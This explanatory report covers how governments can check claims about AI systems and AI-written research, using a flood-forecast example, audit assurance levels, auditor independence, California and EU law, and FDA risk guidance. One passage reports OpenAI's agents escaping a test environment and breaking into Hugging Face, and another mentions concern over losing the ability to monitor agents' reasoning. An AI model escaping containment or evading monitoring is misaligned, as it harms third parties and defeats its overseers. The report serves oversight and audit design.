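# How governments can verify AI systems and the research they produce

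## What verification means for AI systems and for research done by AI

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. Governments need to verify two kinds of claims involving artificial intelligence (AI). The first kind is about an AI system, such as when a company tells a regulator that its system cannot help anyone design a pathogen, or that outside experts tested it for six weeks before release. AI systems themselves produce the second kind, which includes scientific findings, mathematical proofs and reports that recommend policies. A ministry relies on the first kind when it licenses an AI assistant for its staff, and on the second when it changes its flood warnings because of an AI-written study. Good test results for the system in general do not establish that the study is right. The verifier is whoever does the checking, whether a person, a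 public body or another AI system.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their promises, defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can weigh with evidence and arguments. "Our system is safe" is too vague to qualify until someone says what would count against it. The definition does not require certainty. The report uses a separate term, formal verification, for mathematical proof that a technical claim holds under certain assumptions, and most of what a government wants to know will never be proved that way.

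Suppose an AI agent reports to a ministry that a new method improves flood forecasts by 12%. Nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify what was measured or what the method was compared with. The agent could instead report that the new method's average error in predicting a river's peak height one day ahead was 12% smaller than that of the ministry's present method, over the floods of the past five years. Somebody could test that claim and find it false.

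### How an agent turns a question into a paper

A model is a very large mathematical function. Developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on data. On its own, a language model only takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model plus software that acts on that text. If the model's output contains a command, the software runs it, feeds the result back as new text, and repeats this until the agent finishes or the budget runs out. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists the usual additions to a model: planning, tools, memory, self-criticism and repeated execution.

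Evaluators may therefore learn little about the agent by testing the bare model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system, or a whole company, by one part examined in isolation.

A research agent, in the full sense, plans, runs and writes up research with little or no human help. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, use a broader definition that includes any system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, carries out every stage. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how it works on questions in machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer. A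 flood study would go through much the same stages and could go wrong at any of them.

**Literature and plan.** The AI Scientist proposes ideas with an experimental plan for each, then searches a database of papers and discards any idea too close to existing work. The search can miss relevant papers, so the flood agent might overlook a study in which the same method failed on snow-fed rivers. Kong and colleagues point out that giving a model real sources reduces fabrication but does not ensure that the sources are correct or that the model represents them faithfully. The flood agent's plan might also compare the new method with a forecast that the ministry abandoned years ago, which would make almost any method look like an improvement.

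**Code and runs.** The system either adapts a program that people supply or writes its own. Kong and colleagues note that generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. In the flood study, an error in the dates could give the method rainfall data from after the flood had begun. When the AI Scientist works from its own code, it tries many variants and carries the best performer of each experimental stage into the next. This is a sensible way to search, but the winner's score is a risky measure of performance because the best of forty variants owes part of its score to luck. A reader who sees only the winner cannot tell how much.

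**Analysis and write-up.** The system takes notes after each experiment and later uses its notes and plots to fill in a blank paper template. It spends up to 20 rounds looking for literature to cite. Yamada and colleagues list faulty implementations, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures among its common failures. A less visible failure is misattribution, where a number exists in the records but comes from a different run, metric or experiment than the one reported. For example, the 12% might be a true result for one river but be reported as the average for all of them.

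**Self-review.** Finally an AI judge, a language model that grades the work of people or of other AI systems, reviews the paper. Such judges often work from a rubric, a written list of yes-or-no conditions. The worry at this point is the false pass, unsound work that a verifier accepts. Yamada and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on papers submitted to a 2025 conference, and it accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected. In an earlier experiment on human reviewers at another conference, the matching figure was 17%. The humans erred more in the other direction and turned away 52% of the papers that had got in, against 17% for the automated reviewer. Averaged over the two groups of papers, both were right about 66% of the time, but counted over all papers together the humans did better, with 73% correct against 63%. (A rejected paper need not be unsound, so these are not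 quite rates of false passes.)

Early errors carry through to the final result. If the flood agent chose the wrong forecast to compare against, the 12% is of no use to the ministry, even if the code is correct, the runs are genuine and the write-up reports them accurately. A verifier who starts from the finished text and works back to the computer runs will miss this error.

### Five questions about the 12%

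People use "evaluation", "audit" and "replication" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. They answer different questions.

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The ministry could give the agent thirty old forecasting problems with known answers and count how many it gets right. That would show how far to trust the agent's work in general, but it would not test the 12% figure itself.

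An audit is an independent examination of a system, an organisation or a piece of research against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues describe audits of AI companies that include both evaluation, in which auditors measure the company's systems and practices against a standard, and verification, in which they confirm particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. For the flood study, an auditor might check whether the agent's operators fixed the comparison method in advance, kept every run and disclosed the failures. Even if the study met all these criteria, its conclusions about rivers could still be wrong.

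Reproduction means obtaining the same result, in this case the 12%, again from the same data and code. It catches invented numbers and many misattributed ones, if the materials exist. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the traces needed to repeat a run. Reproduction will not catch the slip with the rainfall dates, because the same faulty code gives the same 12% every time.

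Replication means testing the same finding again with new data or a new implementation, though some fields swap the terms "replication" and "reproduction". Another team could reimplement the method from its description, or the ministry could try it on next winter's floods. A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction, because the first result may have been wrong or the new rivers may differ from the old ones. No one should hold AI research to a standard that human research has never met. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2015 project that could replicate only 36% of psychology studies with statistically significant results, and a survey of some 1,500 scientists in which over 70% had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment.

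A formal proof shows that a statement follows from stated assumptions. Software known as a proof assistant can check each step mechanically, and Ding and colleagues treat this as the strongest check available because the result doesn't depend on human or machine judgment. They rank tests that a computer can run and measurements of the physical world next, human judgment well below these, and a model's own opinion last. No proof can establish that a method forecasts floods better, because that depends on how rivers actually behave. But a proof could rule out one source of error by showing that the program never uses data from after the forecast time.

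Whether strong checks exist depends heavily on the subject. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) contrasts an unreleased OpenAI model's machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes, with work in engineering, biotechnology and defence, where he finds checking far behind. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing body and now runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, so he has a stake in this conclusion, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

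### What the verifier gets to see

The answers also depend on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access, with intermediate kinds between them.

With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs to the system and study its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under examination and because an AI system, unlike a firm's hiring managers, can be asked the same question a thousand times. The paper also calls the results guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That seems too strong, since it holds only if the company deploys the version the auditors tested and the system behaves the same way under test as in use. Casper and colleagues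 add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. There are also so many possible inputs that testing can easily miss rare failures.

White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Auditors can then search much more efficiently for inputs that make the system fail. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether an ability that seemed absent was only dormant. A company's claim that its system "cannot" do something is much better supported if fine-tuning doesn't bring out the ability.

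The third kind is access to the organisation's records and staff, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. It covers source code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, records of computing use, incident reports and interviews with employees. The three kinds do not fit on a single scale, because someone with all of a model's weights still cannot see what data it was trained on or which tests the company ran but left out of its report.

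To check the 12% in the flood study, the ministry needs the execution log, the record a machine makes of the commands, code and outputs of a run. It could learn very little about the number from the model's weights. The log lets the ministry establish the number's provenance, which is the recorded path from the reported result back to the data, code and run that produced it. The agent's operator usually holds the log, so the ministry also needs some reason to trust it. One option is an attestation, a signed statement, often made by hardware, that a particular program ran on a particular machine. Another, for work done inside an AI company, is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works there with continuing access to systems and staff.

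### Why a result now costs less than a check

Nobody has directly counted how much research AI does. AI companies publish figures on the automation of their own laboratories, but these are self-reported. For science as a whole, the best evidence is indirect. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, analysed monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Outside computer science, submissions since December 2025 have run 17% above their earlier trend. In mathematics they roughly doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. The increase began shortly after the release of models that can work unaided for long stretches, and it is largest in fields where research can be done at a desk. Contaldi avoided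 software that claims to detect AI text, which is unreliable, so he cannot say which papers AI helped to write or whether they are any good.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) also finds a surge in mathematics, with listings through August up 33.5% from the same period a year earlier. It puts more weight on prolific authors, reporting a 170% rise in the number of authors or author teams with ten or more submissions. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics to a larger number of distinct authors. These findings are compatible because there were few very prolific authors to begin with.

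Producing a paper now takes far less money and time. Kong and colleagues cite about $15 a paper for the AI Scientist, and 100 papers in 228 hours for another system, FARS. As an experiment, Contaldi had an AI agent fetch the data, do the statistics and write the first draft of his own study. This took about 3.75 hours, with some 60 interventions from him, where he would have expected at least a working week. But these figures are for producing any paper, and a sound one takes more money and time. The AI Scientist's makers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, after people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and one scored high enough to get in.

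Checking research has not become easier to the same extent as producing it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that checking can involve reading the original sources, examining assumptions, reproducing a result, consulting another expert, or running an experiment. All of this takes time even when the work turns out to be sound. The length of a text is a poor guide to how much time, because one sentence can contain an assumption that needs days of investigation. The flood agent may finish its report in an afternoon, but a replication on new floods can't be done until those floods occur.

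The supply of checkers has not kept up either. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large journal submission system, where invitations to review more than doubled while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If the two changes cover roughly the same years, the number of accepted invitations stayed about the same. When the number of papers grows k-fold and total checking time stays fixed, each paper gets on average 1/k as much checking time as before.

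Triage has become harder too. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) observes that polished prose, figures and citations used to be weak evidence of care, but stop being evidence once anyone can generate them. Achim models a similar problem mathematically. Journal editors in the model cannot observe quality, so they judge projects by their ambition, which weak researchers find hard to imitate. AI makes imitation easier. To keep telling strong researchers from weak ones, editors must demand ever more ambitious work, which takes longer to review. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, and reviewers offer less time because they see less value in their efforts. But if editors can observe quality directly, making research easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge and can increase it. Achim has not fitted the model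 to data. A government that commissions research is better placed than a journal to observe quality, because it can make payment conditional on receiving logs, code and data.

*The Age of AI Agents* projects that the gap between scientific output and the capacity to verify it will grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold within five years. This extrapolation assumes that output grows as fast as the length of the tasks agents can complete, and that human checking capacity stays constant with no help from machines. Both assumptions may be wrong. Agents can check results as well as produce them, and where checking is mechanical, as with formal proofs, it may become easier as producing results does. Where checking is not mechanical, *Managing Verification Debt* notes that the more capable models that help with it may also produce more interconnected material to check, some of it in fields the researcher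 in charge does not know.

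## Legal powers, access and independence of the verifier

A government can check a company's claims about its AI system only if it has a legal right of access or the company consents. By the end of 2026, the European Union had such a right. A few American states could demand documents and incident reports, while the national governments of the United States and Britain relied on consent.

### What a government can demand

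Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots and agents. Under Article 91, it can demand a model's technical documentation and other information. If this is not enough to determine whether the company complies, or if the Commission is investigating an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the interface that software developers use, or by other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can use these powers to investigate, but it does not have to test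 a model before the company releases it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the state much less. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general enforces civil penalties for noncompliance, and the law protects whistleblowers who disclose serious risks (Governor of California, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes it as a bargain in which companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify what the companies tell them. Public verification is weak so far because SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model. Moses (2026), in *California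 State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that developers write most of the disclosures and that the law sets no standard a model must meet before release.

The Carnegie report names New York and Illinois (SB 315) as states with similar frameworks. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

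In September 2026 California began to regulate AI auditors through two laws, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register from January 2029. Auditors may not examine their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, but companies have an incentive to do so because a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, to their liability if someone later sues over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom then brought the timetable forward by executive order. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom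 Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish its criteria for the verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the register by December 1 of that year.

Testing of AI models is voluntary in Britain and at the federal level in the United States. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under agreements with companies, which negotiate how much access to give and can legally decline. The White House Accord, which President Trump presented to technology companies in late September 2026, did not change this. CNBC describes it as a one-page document that encourages companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. It does not specify how much auditors may see or to whom they report. Trump called it "morally binding", but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced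 in Congress in July 2026, would go further by having the government license private verifiers.

These rules concern the companies that build AI systems, so they would not help the ministry in the flood example find out how an agent arrived at its 12%. An audit under the California laws, for instance, examines whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. The ministry would still depend on its contract with the agent's operator to get the log and code behind the study.

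### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors may both report that they found no problem after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditors must take on trust. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

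| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditors still assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internal values; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | Months | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
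| AAL-3, high | The weights of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company; its hardware; short-notice inspections | Continuous | The hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound | Several million dollars a year |

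Suppose a company claims that its system cannot help anyone design a pathogen. In an AAL-1 audit, outside experts might spend three weeks giving the system dangerous requests with its filters switched off, and then report that they found no evidence of the ability in that time. They could easily miss an ability that only more skilful prompting brings out, and they would have no way of knowing about a second, more capable model the company had not mentioned.

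AAL-2 auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. They would also confirm that the public is using the same system they examined, which closes one of the gaps in black-box testing. They could compare release records with what employees say in interviews to find out whether the company followed its own rules. These checks are enough to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to hide a training run could probably still do so.

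Hiding a training run becomes much harder at AAL-3. Auditors follow major training runs as they happen and account for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed run should leave a gap in the accounts. They can examine anything that worries them without first persuading the company that it is relevant. The remaining risk is that the company has tampered with the monitoring equipment or colluded with the auditors.

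Under AAL-4, verifiers assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independently selected teams check the same claims without relying on each other or on shared tools, so corrupting one team isn't enough to get away with cheating. Inspectors arrive unannounced and interview staff. They use hardware attestations to confirm which programs ran, and they destructively test some of the hardware for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for revealing computing power that the company didn't report, and paid specialists attack the verification system itself. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for claims on which a treaty might depend, such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards.

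It would be safer to say that AAL-4 makes deception difficult and likely to be discovered than to claim, as their summary does, that auditors at this level can rule out significant deception. Their own list of what AAL-4 would miss includes new methods of evasion, compromised hardware supply chains and unknown flaws in the cryptographic tools.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote audits, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, but this recommendation is modest. The levels are a reasoned proposal, and a government cannot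 use them to work out how often each kind of audit would catch a real fault.

A correct audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to lapse when these change materially.

### Who should do the testing

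A government can test systems itself, license private auditors to do it, or have evaluators embedded in the companies. It can also combine these.

Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nine auditing regimes from other industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. They found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that look inside a model, because advanced AI carries serious risks, its audits involve sensitive information, and companies' claims are costly to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could do the black-box testing, along with audits of governance and security, which are already well established elsewhere. They estimate that the public share of this work might still require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction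 the size of the EU or the United States, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do.

State testers have no client to please, and they can handle secret information about weapons. But they must compete for staff with the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

The private sector is small too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI and one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports. Funding is growing quickly. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Finding qualified people will take longer, because an audit may need specialists in biology, cybersecurity, mental health and company governance as well as in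 AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the parts it cannot do.

Embedded evaluators can watch decisions as the company makes them, so their findings are less likely to be outdated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon followed. Anthropic began with staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, who are to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. It acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Without them, an evaluator could have anything from almost no access to nearly as much as an AAL-3 auditor. Evaluators who work beside the same people for months may also become reluctant to embarrass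 them.

Outsiders can investigate an incident at an AI company if the company gives them access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, though it could have refused. METR assigned two employees and a contractor to the investigation and took no payment.

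### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Auditors usually depend on money from the companies they audit. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says funding should eventually come from a common pool or from government. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that she too favours pooled funding. Other industries limit how much an audit firm may earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would work for frontier AI, because there are so few companies to audit.

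Pooled funding would not end evaluators' dependence on companies for access. An evaluator with its own money is still in a weak position if the company can choose a more agreeable one next time. OpenAI did not pay for METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, but METR needs companies to give it access again. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators and asks what they leave unsaid to keep their access.

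Companies also influence what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since explaining in full how testers got past a safeguard could help others do it. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies be allowed to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and that boards and, in some cases, regulators see the full report while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that goes further, asking for evaluators to have full editorial control and for companies to admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff.

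### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with the outside investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI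 accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three researchers feared the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues into silence, and Korbak and Balesni also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI said the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but it did not say what the breach was. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

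The published statements are not enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI gave no particulars that an outsider could check, and the only evidence of what it told the researchers in private is their own account. Somebody may have passed on material that OpenAI had good reason to protect. But even on OpenAI's account, the company wrote the rules on what its staff could tell an outside investigator, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty. Employees who saw this may tell an auditor as little as they can, whether or not the dismissals were fair. Whistleblower laws may not help much, because they protect people who disclose serious dangers, and most of what an auditor needs is ordinary technical explanation. A contract or a law could set out in advance what employees may share with an auditor, and let somebody outside the company settle disputes about it.

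### California's proposed remedies

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent verifiers would test companies' models throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency the state could order a company to shut down a model.

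The report recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or technical competence. It asks the state only to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Assignment looks like the most valuable of the recommendations on independence, because an auditor the company did not choose has less reason to please it. Companies would apparently still pay their auditors, since another recommendation would add a surcharge to the auditors' fees.

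According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary that strongly supports the plan, the state would also receive the auditors' findings unredacted. Companies could then no longer remove bad news before the government saw it, though the public might still see only a summary. Wiblin adds that companies would have to prove that they comply, and that a court could require this proof before a company develops further models. The report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees and shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

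None of this was law when the report went to California's legislature, which was due to return on December 7, 2026. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. It could take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house voted for it, or about three months after the end of a special session if it passed in one. If companies sue, Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules restrict free speech, reach beyond California's borders or allow a shutdown without due process.

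### The case against mandatory audits

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual third-party audits of the most powerful models. His administration now recommends such audits. The recent incidents strengthened the case for them, but some objections remain.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan replies that companies may already run tests for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. If the law requires only a certificate, a company will look for the easiest one. It has less room to do so if the auditor chooses the tests and can follow up anything suspicious, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

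Auditors also need criteria to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. A legislature that wrote today's methods into law might be stuck with bad ones. The Carnegie report acknowledges this danger but warns that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. It proposes collecting evidence through disclosure first and using it to inform later rules. This is sensible, but the companies would supply much of the evidence. Modest compulsory audits of the few largest developers would produce evidence from outside the companies, and the law could leave the details of testing to standards that are easier to revise.

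Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets, since giving an auditor access to model weights creates another way for a thief to reach them. In company mergers, buyers' advisers already examine confidential files in isolated "clean rooms", and AI auditors could work similarly. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried an arrangement that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

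Even an audit that costs several million dollars a year is a small expense for a laboratory that has raised tens of billions, but it could bankrupt a small developer, which is a reason to limit the duty to the largest companies. A shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. If a law requires more deep audits than qualified people can carry out, companies will get shallow ones, and a ministry that sees only the certificate may mistake three weeks of queries for a thorough examination. Requiring every certificate to state its assurance level and expiry conditions would at least let the ministry tell the difference.

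## Choosing which claims to check, and how many

A long research report can contain hundreds of statements, and even a verifier with full access to the evidence will rarely have time to check them all. The verifier needs a list of claims, a way to rank them, and a rule for how many of the less important ones to check.

### Splitting a report into claims

One sentence often contains several claims, and different evidence could disprove each one. Suppose the flood agent writes that the ministry should adopt the new method because its average error over the past five years' floods was 12% smaller than the current method's. That recommendation is justified only if at least six things are true.

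| Claim | Evidence that could show it false | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The study covers all the floods of the past five years | The ministry's own list of floods | The average, if the missing floods were the hard ones |
| The comparison used the ministry's present method | The code, and the ministry's forecasters | The 12% and the recommendation |
| Each forecast used only data from before the forecast time | Dates in the data, and the code that reads them | The 12% and the recommendation |
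| The average error really came out 12% smaller | The execution log | The 12% |
| The gain is more than luck | Results for each flood and for every variant the agent tried | The recommendation |
| Smaller average errors lead to better warnings | Past warnings, and how the new method would have changed them | The recommendation, even if the 12% is right |

The last two claims are not in the agent's sentence. Authors often leave out their assumptions without noticing, so the verifier should start from the recommendation and work back through everything it depends on. The verifier should not let the author draw up the list either, because an author can pad it with obviously true claims, such as the names of the rivers, and so lower the share of bad claims without correcting any of them.

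A safety statement can be split into smaller claims in the same way. Suppose a company says that outside experts tested its system for six weeks before release and found that it cannot help anyone design a pathogen. The verifier can ask who the experts were, whether they had the full six weeks, whether they tested the version that the company released, whether its safety filters were on, which tasks they tried and what they counted as help. The company's records could answer most of these questions, but they cannot show that more skilful testers would also have failed to get help from the system.

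Splitting a conclusion into claims also shows how fragile it is. If a recommendation needs ten claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

### Ranking claims by what an error would cost

For each claim, the verifier can ask what the government would do differently if the claim were false. If the answer is "nothing", the claim can wait. Otherwise its priority should depend on how much harm the wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to undo.

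Drug regulation has the most developed official version of this idea. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out seven steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the AI model's "context of use", and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

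The context of use is the model's exact role in answering the question, including whether other evidence will also be considered. The risk depends on two factors, which the company rates separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong, whatever part the model played. The higher the risk, the stricter the tests the model must pass and the more the FDA may ask to see.

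The guidance describes two invented cases. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials was observed in hospital for 24 hours. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model would be the only basis for that choice, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction outside hospital, so the consequence is also high, and the FDA rates the risk as high.

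In the other case, an AI system examines images of every vial of an injectable drug to check whether the vial contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch. This second source of evidence makes the model's influence low and brings the risk down to medium.

The same model can therefore need very different amounts of checking in different uses. The FDA took the core of its scheme from an engineering standard for medical devices. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies that standard to a computer simulation of the plates surgeons use to repair broken ribs. In one use the simulation replaces physical tests of a modified design, while in another it supplements them and the decision is based mainly on the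 physical tests.

The ministry could rate its flood study this way. If it plans to switch to the new method based only on the 12% figure, influence is high. Consequence is also high, because a missed warning can kill people. The ministry could lower the influence by running both methods side by side for a winter while its forecasters keep relying on the old one.

The FDA's matrix has no separate rating for how hard an error is to undo, and a government should add one. The ministry can return to its old forecasting method in a day, as long as it has kept that method running. But if it uses the same study to set the height of a flood wall, it may not discover the error for twenty years, and by then the wall will be expensive to raise.

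### The status of the FDA framework and its European counterpart

The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, although the comment period had closed in April 2025 (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*). It would not be legally binding even in final form. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency's chief AI officer and the commissioner who championed AI have both left, though the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

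The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a final reflection paper in September 2024 that also takes a risk-based approach and prefers transparent models, whose workings people can follow. In January 2026 the EMA and FDA issued ten joint principles, which include a clear context of use and checks in proportion to risk. The principles are voluntary, as Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) notes. Europe's drug industry still wants more detail, and its trade association has asked the EMA for risk-based guidance on AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

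In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA put forward a related scheme for medical devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the scheme's two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinician review of samples. That trade makes sense only where someone would notice an error soon and could still reverse it.

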